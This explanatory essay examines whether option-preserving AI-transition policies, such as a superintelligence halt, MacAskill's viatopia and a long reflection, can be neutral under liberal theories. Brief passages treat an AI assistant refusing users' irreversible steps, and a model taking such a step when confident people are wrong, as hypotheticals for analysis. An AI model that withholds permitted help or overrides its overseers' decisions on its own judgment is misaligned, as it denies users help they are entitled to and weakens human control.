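# Neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect in policies that keep options open during the AI transition

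## Why keeping options open is said to be neutral

An option-preserving policy is an interim rule that avoids steps nobody can undo, so that later decisions stay possible. Since about 2020, some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed such policies for the AI transition, the period in which AI systems may match and then far exceed human ability. They fear lock-in, an arrangement that makes one set of values or rulers very hard to displace later. People disagree deeply about what a good future would contain, and supporters often present option-preserving policies as a way to act now without taking a side. Liberals have long made a similar argument about the state, that it should take no side between its citizens' views of the good life, and their critics have doubted that it could or should.

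### Keeping options open and keeping things as they are

The policies vary a good deal. A halt to building superintelligence would bar everyone from developing AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, at least until developers could meet some agreed condition. An AI instructed to avoid irreversible actions would stop and ask people to decide whenever its task required one. A period of collective reflection would postpone permanent decisions, such as who owns the resources of space, until people had argued them through.

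Keeping options open sometimes requires changing the status quo. A status-quo policy keeps some present arrangement in place for the time being, which often preserves options, as a halt would, but not always. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research institute that studies the AI transition, treats keeping options open as delaying events that could force civilisation onto one path. MacAskill says the United States is very permissive about private extraction of resources in space. Keeping that policy would preserve the status quo, but it might close options for good. The sun puts out about a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth, so whichever country or company reached those resources first could turn a short technical lead into a permanent material one. Preserving options here requires new restrictions. MacAskill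 also wants communication tools that autocracies would find hard to censor, which would change present arrangements too.

New institutions can also keep options open, provided they expire. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members founded it under interim agreements, began negotiating definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Measures like these do more than leave things alone, so anyone who defends them as neutral needs some other argument.

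### Viatopia and the long reflection

Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026), an essay by MacAskill, sets out the main example of an outlook that puts open options near its centre. He defines viatopia, a name meaning "by way of this place", as an intermediate state of society that is "on track for a near-best future", without specifying what that future would contain. He compares this to a teenager who does not know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open, and to adventurers lost in the wilderness who do not know where to go but know that they should climb to higher ground and look.

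MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians work out an ideal end-state and aim at it. He thinks their record is bad because each generation has been confident about the perfect society, and its descendants have found the errors obvious. The second approach is to set no end-state and solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill has more sympathy for this but thinks it fails when many huge problems arrive together, because it offers no way to rank them. For example, a protopian has no principled way to decide whether to speed AI up to cure disease sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and may simply choose the earlier benefit.

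MacAskill's provisional sketch of a viatopia includes some all-purpose social resources, such as abundance and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes open options, deliberation in which better arguments win out over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the whole structure. That stability would have to last, even though the proposal otherwise aims to keep things from becoming permanent. He accepts this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, he endorsed a comparison with the American Constitutional Convention, where about forty people agreed on procedures that left later generations room to experiment. This was a kind of lock-in, but a far more open-ended one than giving absolute power to one family would have been.

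The idea grew out of an earlier proposal by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord for a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, would debate the nature of the good life before doing anything permanent. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one of several candidates for viatopia. Another is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals, members may leave, and no community may impose its ideal on the rest.

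How long the reflection should last matters more than it may seem. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, quote MacAskill's 2022 view that it might be worth reflecting for many centuries. They point out that an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would be roughly 360 times larger after two centuries. A society that wanted to finish reflecting before it changed radically would have to block even modest growth, and they wonder whether it would also need to ban AI development and space settlement. They add that liberal societies have arguably been reflecting for centuries already, in which case it is unclear what anyone is proposing. MacAskill has since partly conceded the point, writing that with superintelligence to help, the process might not take long in calendar time. That weakens the objection about growth but raises another, which Goldstein and Salib also make. If an AI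 did the reflecting in an hour and reached conclusions that most people rejected, somebody would have to decide whether those people must obey.

The viatopia essay, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum as *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), uses the word "neutrality" only in a footnote. There MacAskill defines "liberal neutrality" as the ideal that the state should have no view on the moral good. The footnote is attached to the sentence that introduces protopianism, so he is relating liberal neutrality to an outlook he goes on to find insufficient, and the footnote doesn't show that he calls viatopia neutral.

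MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes viatopia as a condition in which many moral points of view can flourish and many futures remain open. He told 80,000 Hours that it fits many ultimate visions of a good society and avoids committing to a narrow one. The same idea appears in his earlier work. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, reads the 2022 book as an argument against imposing present values on later generations, who may disagree and will probably know more.

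People with very different values can use the concept of viatopia because its definition doesn't specify a theory of value. MacAskill supplements the informal definition with a numerical one. He takes a best feasible outcome to be one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 60 per cent chance of such an outcome and a 40 per cent chance of a worthless one would qualify. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible and a conservationist who wants the Earth's biosphere left intact can both use this definition, though they may disagree about which societies meet it.

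Goldstein and Salib found a different gap in the definition. Suppose a small, well-meaning group could seize power with a 20 per cent chance of producing a society worth half the maximum, while liberal institutions would certainly produce one worth 45 per cent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 per cent of the maximum, but only the coup could reach the viatopian threshold. Goldstein and Salib are not certain which route viatopianism recommends. The sensible reply is that nobody should maximise the chance of crossing a threshold, but that does not follow from the definition alone.

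Readers on the forum raised practical objections. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so nobody can design a process in which "better arguments" win until somebody settles what makes them better. Wei Dai's objection is the more awkward one for neutrality, because a traditionalist who thinks scripture is a good argument and a secular philosopher who does not will want different rules of debate, and those rules have to be set before the debate begins.

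### The liberal idea and its critics

A conception of the good is a person's or group's view of what makes a life or a society worthwhile. It may be religious or secular, and worked out in detail or barely put into words. Liberal neutrality is, roughly, the doctrine that the state should not take sides between such conceptions.

The American philosopher John Rawls, whose work set the terms of this debate, started from two observations, both of which *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes from his *Political Liberalism*. The first is that lasting disagreement over fundamental doctrines is the normal result of people reasoning under free institutions, so a government could end it only by oppression. The second is that citizens who make law together hold coercive power over one another. Together, these mean that the majority will force people to live under rules whose grounds those people may have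 good reason to reject. Rawls concluded that the basic terms of political life need a justification that does not depend on any one conception of the good. Place (2025) describes the resulting test as whether all reasonable citizens could accept the terms, whatever their view of the good life.

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, reached a similar conclusion by starting from equality. He argued that a government must treat its citizens as equals, and that it fails to do so if it prefers one conception of the good to another, because it then ranks some citizens' lives above others'. A neutralist can still believe that some ways of living are better than others. Place classes Dworkin as a kind of perfectionist, someone who holds this belief, even though Dworkin wants the state to stay neutral.

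Most perfectionists, by contrast, hold that the state may, and perhaps must, promote good lives. The introduction to *The liberal state should not be neutral* (Wall 2022) explains that Joseph Raz combined this view with liberalism by treating autonomy as a fundamental human good. For Raz, the state protects freedom because a self-directed life is a better life, and such a life needs a range of worthwhile options. He could easily have supported a policy that keeps options open, but he would have denied that its supporters had avoided a judgment about the good, because valuing open options involves a judgment about what kind of life is good.

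MacAskill argues that power and options should stay dispersed because nobody yet knows what the best future looks like, and any single ruler probably has the wrong moral view. Liberals such as Rawls and Dworkin instead base their case for neutrality on what people owe to those who disagree with them. Their argument therefore gives even someone who is certain about the good, and happens to be right, a reason to wait, while MacAskill's does not.

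### From the state to the AI developer

The liberal demand for neutrality applies directly to acts of states. It therefore covers a halt to superintelligence or an enforced long reflection, since either would take a law or a treaty. An instruction to an AI system to avoid irreversible actions usually comes from a company, and in that case the demand applies only by analogy.

The demand is extended to such companies because they have acquired something like the power that worried Rawls. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Wiblin (2026) reports MacAskill's concern that a handful of people inside AI companies set the dispositions of systems that millions consult on politics and ethics. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) notes that the public experiences the power of private technology firms as quasi-public. The companies have partly accepted the role.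 According to *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), many say that their models are neutral or that they are trying to make them so.

The analogy is weakest over consent, coercion and exit. Users choose a chatbot and accept its terms, whereas hardly anyone agrees to be governed by the state they are born in. That makes a company's partiality look more like a newspaper's than a government's. But users can't vote out the people who run the company, as citizens of a democracy can vote out their rulers. Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that authority to govern has to come from the governed community through democratic procedures. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, whose decisions often seem reasonable and procedurally impeccable, but which lacks authority because a company created it unilaterally. A perfectly neutral developer would also lack authority, because neutrality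 answers a complaint about how someone uses power but doesn't show why they should have it.

Lazar argues that power can need justification even without coercion. Coercion seems to be the clearest difference between governments and AI companies, since no AI company can imprison anybody. He imagines an online world called Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes forbidden acts impossible. Nobody there can steal or send a message the designers have banned. This world needs no police and no duty to obey, but it is still fair to ask what gives the designers the right to decide. An AI that declines irreversible steps governs similarly, by withholding help. A person who depends on that help loses an option without receiving an order.

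While several developers compete, a dissatisfied user can switch to another system, so a partisan system does limited harm. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) therefore allows AI built for advocacy, as long as some widely trusted pluralist systems exist. Giving up AI altogether is harder, and Lazar thinks the benefits of systems like these are too great for people to do so. Competition may also end. Forethought describes how a project that controlled superintelligence might grow into something like a world government. Its board would decide whom the system obeys, and the system's labour might soon make up almost the whole economy. At that point nobody could leave, and the developer would actually be a state.

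### Neutral reasons and unequal results

Suppose that governments agree to a halt, and the only reason they give is that humanity should have time to decide. That reason doesn't rank one way of life above another. But a religious community that wants no superintelligence ever gets what it wants for as long as the halt lasts, while a patient who hoped that AI would find a cure may die waiting. A defender of open options must first settle whether the reasons for a policy can be neutral when its results are so uneven. The answer depends on distinguishing between different kinds of neutrality.

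According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Rawls thought neutrality of results was unattainable. Raz doubted that any serious political morality could avoid shaping which conceptions of the good prosper, but he allowed that neutrality can be a matter of degree. That suggests a more modest defence, that a halt may favour the religious community somewhat and still take sides less than the alternative MacAskill mentions, which is building a classical utilitarian AI and handing the future over to it. Can supporters of keeping options open defend anything more than that comparison, and how would they measure which policy takes sides less?

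## Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification

### What Rawls claimed for his theory

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls complains that some connotations of the word "neutrality" are "highly misleading" and that others suggest principles nobody could put into practice (quoted in Da Silveira 1996, *Deux conceptions de la neutralité de l'état*). He distinguished three meanings of the word. A political theory can be neutral in its procedure, meaning how its defenders argue for its principles, in its aims, or in its effects, so that no conception of the good does better or worse than its rivals because of it. Klosko, in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, reports that Rawls claimed only neutrality of aim for his own theory.

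Rawls gave up neutrality of effect because he thought no state could achieve it. He presumably did not claim procedural neutrality either, because his argument starts from moral ideas. Klosko identifies two: that society should be a fair system of cooperation, and that citizens are people who can form and revise a view of the good and live with others on fair terms. Someone who thinks society exists to carry out God's commands would not start from these ideas.

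Even neutrality of aim needed a limit. *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (Rawls, 1988) lists "permissible comprehensive conceptions of the good" among the ideas Rawls's theory uses. A comprehensive conception covers most of what matters in a life, and a permissible one is compatible with the principles of justice, which take priority over any conception of the good. Without that limit, a state would have to avoid hindering people whose idea of a good life involves robbing or ruling everyone else.

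The limit matters because option-preserving policies, such as a halt or a long reflection, are meant to stop any movement that wants to settle the future alone and make its values permanent. These policies would fail the test of neutrality of aim if it covered every conception of the good. With the limit in place, their supporters can reply that seizing the future is impermissible, as theft is. This reply works against a coup, but less well against a peaceful majority who share a faith and want to bind their descendants to it, since they take nothing from anyone now alive. To rule that out as well, supporters need the further moral premise that people not yet born have a claim to choose for themselves. That premise is plausible, but many traditions that value loyalty to ancestors would dispute it.

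### How aims and reasons come apart

In *Neutrality and Utility* (1990), Arneson begins with the ideal of tolerance, under which the state does not pursue policies aimed at favouring one religious sect over another. He distinguishes this rule about aims from a rule about what he calls procedure, meaning roughly the reasons behind a policy. Patten adopts the distinction in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) but calls the second rule neutrality of "justification", which is clearer. On his definitions, a state breaches neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful. It breaches neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for the policy involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception. The aim is the state of affairs policymakers want to bring about, and the justification is why they want it.

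A policy can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a government might build temples for a small pacifist sect in a violent border province because more pacifists would mean fewer clashes. The policy fails the test of aim because the government wants the sect to grow. It passes the test of justification because the government's reason is peace, and it has no opinion on whether the sect's way of life is good.

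Some rulers might believe that their church teaches the truth, and that its teaching forbids forcing anyone's conscience. They therefore grant equal freedom to all faiths, without trying to help their own church, and may even expect it to lose members. Their aim is neutral, but their justification is not, because it rests on the belief that their church is right.

Some supporters of keeping options open are in the same position as those rulers. A total utilitarian, who thinks the best future is the one with the greatest sum of happiness, may favour a long reflection because a hasty decision could forfeit an enormous number of happy lives. If she has no plan to convert anybody, her aim is neutral, but her justification is not, because it relies on one contested view of what makes a future good. Someone else may favour a halt because he thinks only God should create minds, and his justification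 is not neutral either. The same treaty could satisfy both of them, as well as someone whose reasons are entirely neutral.

### An established church with a neutral reason

Patten thinks that both tests let too much through. His example is an established church, which seems about as partial as a state policy can be. If legislators establish the church because they think its teaching is true, they fail the test of justification. But suppose they don't know whether it is true, and think only that associating the state with the majority's religion will strengthen the state's authority in the eyes of many citizens and so make it better at everything else it does. Patten concludes that this intention is neutral. The legislators aim at a more effective state and want one because it would be useful, but members of other religions still live under a state that officially prefers the majority's religion.

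Whether the legislators pass the test of aim depends on how the scheme is meant to work. If the state only uses the prestige the church already has, they can be indifferent to whether the church gains or loses members. If the scheme works only by increasing church attendance, they want the church to succeed as a means to something else, like the government that builds temples in the border province. Patten's definition of aim includes making a conception more successful, and it makes no exception for people who want this for some further purpose. A stricter reader could therefore conclude that some established churches fail the test of aim, although those whose existing prestige the state only uses would still pass.

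A similar case could easily arise in the AI transition. A government or company might give its AI systems the moral outlook of the local majority as a temporary default while the larger questions stay open. It could do this without believing the majority is right. Its only reason might be that people will trust a system whose moral outlook resembles their own, and that an interim arrangement needs trust to survive. This reason doesn't involve ranking one way of life above another, but the minority would still have to deal every day with a system built around other people's convictions.

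One response is that the partiality in such cases does not lie in the reasons. Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, argues that state endorsement of a religion can lower the civic standing of non-believers even when it coerces nobody. This explains what is wrong with both the church that borrows prestige and the AI default. It also means that neutral aims and reasons may be necessary for a neutral policy but are not sufficient. Patten draws the same conclusion and turns to how the policy itself treats people.

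### Whose reasons count

A treaty to halt superintelligence would have thousands of authors, so it may be hard to say which of their reasons is the reason for the treaty. Some would fear extinction, some would object on religious grounds, some would want to protect jobs, and a few would own companies that would benefit from a halt.

Grill (2012), in *Neutrality as a Constraint on Political Reasoning*, examines the answers that George Sher, a critic of liberal neutrality, considered in his book *Beyond Neutrality*. The obvious answer is to look at the motives of the people who made the policy. Sher had two objections. First, many people act together to make a law, most of them have mixed motives, and nobody can reliably find out what those motives were. Second, if motives decide whether a law is neutral, legislators could make a non-neutral law neutral by repealing it and passing it again,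 word for word, with neutral motives.

Sher therefore looked at the arguments that people could give. He tried three versions:

- A law is neutrally justifiable if some possible argument for it has only neutral moral premises. This is too weak, because somebody can always produce a bad argument with neutral premises.
- The argument must also contain no falsehoods or mistakes of inference, and must give a stronger reason for the law than any argument gives for any alternative. This is too strong, because a law can be second best without taking anyone's side.
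- The argument must contain no implausible premises or obvious fallacies, and must provide "a justification of reasonable strength". Sher settled on this one, and left it to whoever is deliberating to judge what is plausible and reasonable.

Grill objects to that last part. If a minister honestly believes a bad argument with neutral premises, her policy counts as neutral for her. Critics can say that she is mistaken but not that she is partial, even when the only good arguments for her policy are partisan. The repeal trick also becomes possible again, since a legislature could persuade itself of a neutral argument and pass the same law again. Grill proposes to stop classifying laws as neutral or partial and instead treat neutrality as a filter on reasoning that excludes non-neutral reasons from decisions about any law. Letting one in may make no difference, because the neutral reasons may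 have been sufficient without it.

According to *Perfectionism for Neutralists* (Lowry 2011), the reasons for a state action are "sufficient" if they remain adequate without any support from controversial claims about what gives life value and meaning, about ultimate human nature, or about our relationship to reality in the largest sense. This standard is demanding, but people can apply it without knowing anyone's motives.

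It gives a fairly practical procedure for assessing the treaty. A reader first sets aside the claims that only God should create minds and that a life without paid work is empty. This leaves two reasons, the risk of catastrophe and the wish of many people to have a say, which the reader then compares with the text. A halt that lasts until developers meet an agreed safety condition fits the first reason well. A permanent ban on AI tutors and companions in the same treaty would not follow from either reason, so it would probably reflect somebody's view of how people ought to live.

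The same comparison helps to expose a neutral reason offered as cover. Legislators who care only about the state's authority should be willing to consider other ways of getting it, such as public ceremonies that include every faith. If they refuse even to discuss these, it is fair to suspect that they favor the church for its own sake. Sher was right that a policy need not beat every alternative to count as neutral. But if a policy does much worse than an obvious alternative at achieving its stated aim, there must be some other explanation for it. That explanation may simply be a mistake, since committees also write poor treaties by accident.

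None of these procedures would detect a company that supports a halt because it is ahead and wants its rivals to stop. Wanting to stay ahead is an interest, hardly a conception of the good, so a policy can pass both tests and still exist because of someone's financial interests.

### Neutrality that rests on a value

So far the question has been whether a particular policy has neutral reasons. Someone may then ask why policymakers should restrict themselves to neutral reasons, and whether the justification for this restriction is itself neutral.

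Patten thinks a neutral policy does not need a neutral justification. He distinguishes theories that put neutrality upstream, as a master principle that every other justification must satisfy, from theories that put it downstream, as something that follows from other values. Downstream neutrality is familiar outside philosophy, where people can act neutrally for reasons that are not neutral. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to keep the friendship of Sweden, which has already decided to stay neutral. A constitution's framers might protect speech whatever its content because they think, as John Stuart Mill did, that open argument reveals the truth.

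Patten's own theory is based on the value of fair opportunity for self-determination, which means a fair chance for people to live by the conception of the good they actually have. He doubts that it would be useful to call this value neutral, and he doesn't see that as a problem. Because he doesn't claim a neutral starting point, he avoids an objection that Thomas Nagel raised against Rawls, that Rawls's supposedly neutral starting point already favours an individualist view in which the best thing for anyone is to pursue their own path without interference.

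The value that downstream neutrality rests on also limits it. Patten says that the state has no reason to be neutral towards conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination. Someone who held such a conception and demanded neutral treatment would contradict himself, because he would be claiming a fair opportunity that he wanted the state to deny to others. The state has a weighty reason to be neutral towards other conceptions, but other considerations can sometimes outweigh it.

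Charles Larmore thinks liberals also need "a neutral justification of neutrality", and he counts Rawls as an ally. Gerald Gaus, in *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, finds in Larmore's work a distinction between two levels of neutrality. Mill's principles have first-level neutrality because they do not take sides between ways of life. On Larmore's reading, they lack second-level neutrality because Mill defends them by appealing to the value of individuality, which reasonable people dispute. Freeman makes the same point about many philosophers. Locke relied on God's commands, Kant on moral autonomy, Bentham on utility, and Hayek on minimising coercion.

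Rawls's attempt relied on a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own conceptions of the good. *Neutrality* (2014), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, explains how they can still choose. Rawls assumes they have an interest in developing two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for forming a conception of the good, and he maintains that this does not assume the truth of any religious or philosophical doctrine. Freeman defends the assumption by saying that everyone needs these capacities to take part in a democratic society, whether or not they think autonomy is valuable in itself.

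Klosko objects that Rawls never produced evidence that citizens share the ideas the argument starts from, and that even those who agree on words like "free" and "equal" may understand them very differently. He also notes that Rawls conceded in a late book that his view favours liberal doctrines over others.

The legal scholar Michael Perry wrote, "There is no neutral justification for neutral political justification." Iwasa (2010) quotes his argument and agrees with it in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*. Perry reasons that for any contested choice a government makes, different conceptions of the good imply that the political community ought to do different things, so whoever justifies the choice must side with one of them. The decision to be neutral is itself such a choice, because neutral politics competes with theocratic and Stalinist politics, among others.

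The first part of this argument overlooks that a government can reject what a conception of the good recommends without judging the conception itself. A town council might close a cracked bridge that pilgrims believe they have a duty to cross. It rules against the pilgrims because the bridge may fall, and it makes no judgment about the worth of pilgrimage, so its justification is neutral by Patten's definition. But a pilgrim may think that religious duty ought to count in the council's decision and outweigh safety. The council has left such duties out, and it cannot defend doing so without asserting something the pilgrim denies. Leaving them out is a choice about how to do politics, and here Perry seems to be right.

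His conclusion counts against anyone who claims second-level neutrality, but not against Patten. Supporters of option-preserving policies would do better to follow Patten and name the value they rely on. That value might be that everyone, including people not yet born, should have a fair chance to influence how the future goes. Supporters could then say that a group intent on imposing its own values for ever has no claim to neutral treatment, but they could not say this about everyone who opposes them. They would still owe neutral treatment to a patient who wants faster AI progress in the hope of a cure, and to a believer who fears that centuries of organised doubt would wear away her community's faith, because neither denies anyone else's self-determination.

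### The reasons for keeping options open

MacAskill's main reason for keeping options open is uncertainty about what the best future looks like. This reason passes Patten's test of justification because it does not judge any conception of the good to be better than another. It implies that no one can be sure enough of any conception to act on it for everybody.

The argument from uncertainty does less well on stricter tests. Da Silveira lists several rules called neutral justification, one of which forbids any justification that people can contest, and people can contest moral uncertainty. A believer who holds that God has revealed how to live does not think the question is open, and has to reject MacAskill's premise to keep her faith as she understands it. Lowry's version also seems to exclude the argument, since a claim about how much anyone can know of the good is arguably a controversial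 claim about our relationship to reality. The argument is neutral only among people who have doubts or are willing to act as if they did.

An argument from fair process avoids this difficulty, because the believer can accept that other people are entitled to a say without doubting her own faith. It rests on a moral value, equal standing in shared decisions, so it has first-level neutrality without second-level neutrality. A theocrat who thinks the faithful should decide for everyone will reject it.

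Survival is the justification most likely to pass every test. Freeman, following Locke, holds that a government can legitimately promote civil interests that all citizens share, such as life, liberty and health. A halt that prevents a catastrophe protects people's lives whatever they want to do with them. But this reason supports avoiding only irreversible steps that threaten lives or basic liberties. It gives little guidance on who should own space resources or whether anyone should be allowed to send the first settlers, so on those subjects the supporters of open options have to rely on uncertainty or fair process.

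Some liberals have hoped to avoid such questions. Bruce Ackerman, as Da Silveira explains, recommended that citizens who disagree about moral truth say nothing about it in politics and keep it off the state's agenda. A long reflection would eventually do the opposite, by making that disagreement the main public business of perhaps several generations. An option-preserving policy can still seem to follow Ackerman's advice, because it settles nothing for now.

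The reasons for a policy may matter in a further way when the policy is an instruction to an AI system. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a document describing the values and behaviour the company wants from its AI model, Claude. According to the announcement, the document explains Anthropic's intentions and the reasons behind them, and its content directly shapes how the model behaves. A law against theft works in much the same way whatever the legislators' reasons were. But if a developer trains a model on reasons as well as rules, changing a reason while keeping the rule could change what the model does in situations the rule doesn't mention. For example, a model that avoids irreversible steps because people might be mistaken may take such a step when it is confident that they are not, whereas a model that avoids them because other people have a right to decide has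 less reason to do so. Sher's puzzle about repealing a law and passing it again for better reasons therefore loses some of its force here, because the new reasons would be part of the new policy.

### Neutrality as sticking to a purpose

Under liberal tests, a policy's neutrality depends on its makers' reasons. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, developed a different test for automated systems, under which a system is neutral only if nothing outside its purpose affects its results. Many photocopiers, for example, will not copy banknotes. They are not neutral, because protecting the integrity of the currency interferes with their purpose, which is to copy. A search engine is neutral only if nothing except relevance affects how it ranks pages. The European Union fined Google €2.42 billion after finding that its search engine unfairly favoured the company's own shopping service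 over competitors. On Phillips-Brown's account, favouring that service breached neutrality because financial interests had overridden relevance.

This test gives very different answers from the liberal ones. It excludes the commercial motive, which they allowed. If an assistant's purpose is to help its user, the test also counts an AI assistant that declines to take irreversible steps as non-neutral, because the value of keeping options open overrides that purpose. Like the copier with the banknote, the assistant would be non-neutral even if the developer's reason passed every test in political philosophy. But a program designed to write propaganda for one party would be neutral in this sense if nothing but that purpose affected what it wrote.

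Phillips-Brown does not think this should trouble anyone much, because neutrality of this kind is neither good nor bad in itself. A search engine should refuse to return images of child abuse, even though doing so overrides relevance. It matters instead which outside values play a part, and what part they play. Calling an assistant's caution neutral therefore does nothing to defend it. A developer who wants to defend it should argue that keeping options open is worth some loss of helpfulness.

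Phillips-Brown also argues that a fully neutral search engine is impossible, because relevance has several dimensions and the concept does not determine how to weigh them. For someone who searches for "hurricane", one page may be more detailed, while another discusses a more famous storm. The searcher's purpose sometimes determines how much each of these should count, but a child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no purpose specific enough. The designer then has to use some other value to rank the pages. Phillips-Brown says that such a value supplements relevance, whereas Google's financial interests overrode it.

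A newspaper that can interview only one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, cannot be neutral both between candidates and between parties, even if it chooses at random. If it draws lots among the six candidates, each has an equal chance, but the chance that it interviews a Republican is two-thirds. If it draws lots between the parties first, each party has an equal chance, but each Democrat has a one in four chance and each Republican one in eight.

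Local neutrality, which excludes outside values of one named kind, is still possible. A search company can ensure, and truthfully say, that no political value affects its rankings. That would show that it had not tried to favour a party, which is close to neutrality of aim. Phillips-Brown imagines a small party that struggles for public attention. The search engine gives a lot of weight to how prominent a topic already is, so pages about the party rank low and the party stays obscure. Nobody at the company intended this, but the party can still complain, because the company could just as well have given prominence less weight and nothing in the idea of relevance ruled that out.

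## Neutrality of effect and neutrality of treatment

### What neutrality of effect measures

Phillips-Brown's small party complains about how the search engine affects it, regardless of what anyone at the company intended. Complaints like this appeal to neutrality of effect. In Patten's outline of policymaking, a state with intentions I adopts policy P, which it can expect to have effects E. Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification concern I, and neutrality of effect concerns E. For Patten, a state violates neutrality of effect if its policy makes some conception of the good more or less successful relative to an appropriate baseline, and the state does not also adopt offsetting policies that change the success of rival conceptions to the same degree.

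The clause about offsetting lets a state make up for an unequal policy with another policy. A halt to superintelligence would set back the ideal of people who hope to merge with machines, but it could still be neutral in effect if the same government advanced that ideal equally in some other way.

The formula also concerns changes, not final positions. Suppose one church has 900,000 members and another has 100,000, and a policy raises the membership of each by 10%. The larger church is still nine times the size of the smaller, but the policy has had the same proportional effect on both. In absolute terms, however, the larger church has gained 90,000 members and the smaller 10,000, and "to the same degree" could refer to either measure.

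A conception's success can mean its popularity (how many people hold it) or its realisability (how easily they can live by it). Patten adapts this distinction from Raz, who used it to separate a milder version of neutrality from a more radical one. Iwasa reports that the milder version covers only each person's chances of living by the ideal they already have, while the radical version also covers how likely people are to adopt one ideal rather than another. Raz assumed that supporters of neutrality meant the radical version, since they said little about which they meant. Wojciech Sadurski, a legal philosopher who defended neutrality against Raz, called the radical version an impossible and unnecessary burden and thought the milder one realistic.

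A long reflection could satisfy the milder version but fail the radical one. Governments might leave every religious community free to worship and teach as it liked, so that no believer found her faith harder to practise. But if public life centred on questioning every view of the good, fewer of her grandchildren might share her faith. Over several generations the reflection would probably fail the milder version too, because many religious practices need a congregation, and losing enough members makes a faith harder to practise for those who remain.

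Raz also distinguished neutral acts by the reasons behind them. Someone practises principled neutrality if they help or hinder the parties equally, and do so for reasons that depend on the effects being equal. By-product neutrality requires only that the effects be equal, even if by accident. Engineers thinking only about safety might draft a halt that happened to burden every way of life about equally. This would be by-product neutrality, and if the burdens later became unequal, the engineers' reasons for the halt would not require them to change it. Principled neutrality is also more demanding than neutrality of aim. A government that has never heard of a small sect does not aim to help or harm it, but it also isn't trying to affect the sect and its rivals equally.

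Raz also distinguishes comprehensive from narrow neutrality. Comprehensive neutrality means helping or hindering both sides equally in everything relevant to the conflict. Narrow neutrality requires this only for things the two sides would not want if they weren't fighting. In a war, a country that supplies weapons to one side breaches both kinds, while a country that goes on supplying food to one side breaches only comprehensive neutrality.

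Raz thought that conflicts between conceptions of the good are always comprehensive, because people use the whole of life in pursuing a good life and nothing in the conflict corresponds to the food. Sadurski replied that each conception usually needs some specific resources and protections, and that others hardly affect its competition with rival conceptions. People who disagree about banning obscene literature can agree that their dispute concerns only that area of law, even if they disagree about which law would be neutral. If a militantly atheist state prevents a man from becoming a priest, it can't compensate him with sports facilities or foreign travel. Iwasa objects that letting him become a priest would not be neutral towards people who want an atheist community. That is true, but Sadurski claimed only that people can narrow a conflict down, and the conflict in Iwasa's objection is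 already fairly narrow.

Whether Sadurski's reply helps a supporter of open options depends on what the policy restricts. A rule about who may mine asteroids creates only a narrow conflict, because it matters a great deal to some people but very little to most. Raz seems to be closer to the truth about a halt to superintelligence. The same technology might grow food, design weapons, cure diseases and teach children, so people with almost any conception of the good have some use for it or some reason to fear it.

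Even equal help can be unfair. The philosopher Alan Montefiore imagined two children who each ask their father to take their side in a dispute. The older child is stronger and more resourceful and will win if the father stays out of it. If he helps or hinders both equally, the older one still wins. The father has been neutral, but the younger child may find this a very odd form of neutrality. Raz concluded that neutrality and fairness are different, and that in some situations nobody has even a provisional reason to be neutral. Similarly, a halt that stopped every AI company at its present level would treat them all equally but keep the leading company ahead.

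### Why most liberals gave it up

Most philosophers reject neutrality of effect with one quick argument, which Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, sets out roughly as follows:

1. A state is not neutral in effect if anything it does leaves one conception of the good better placed than its rivals.
2. Any law, institution or policy is bound to affect the conceptions that citizens hold unequally.
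3. So neutrality of effect is impossibly strong.

Rawls's reasons for giving up the ideal would rule out getting round this argument by correcting each unequal law with another. He thought that a state cannot help influencing which doctrines last and gain followers, and that trying to counteract this influence is futile. He also doubted that anyone could find out, for political purposes, how deep the influence goes, and officials can't work out how to offset an effect they can't measure.

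Iwasa supports the second premise with an example. Suppose people differ only in how much they want of a single good, too much is as unsatisfactory as too little, and the state must provide the same amount for everyone. If one person wants −4 and another wants 6, the state can provide 1, which is 5 away from each. If a third person who wants 1 arrives, no amount is equally far from all three, so whatever the state provides will favour somebody. Iwasa adds that the state could come closer to neutrality by providing an absurd amount, such as 1,000. That is 1,004, 994 and 999 away from what the three people want, so the distances are nearly equal as ratios. But the largest difference between any two distances is now 10, compared with 5 when the state provides 1, and it is hard to see why this is more neutral.

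The example is harsher than it needs to be because it has only one dimension. If three people's wishes differ in two respects, there is normally a point equally far from all three, at the centre of the circle through their positions. With more people, the state generally needs more dimensions for such a point to exist, about one fewer than the number of distinct positions. The point may also be far from what anybody wants. Iwasa's conclusion is therefore probably right for a country with thousands of conceptions of the good.

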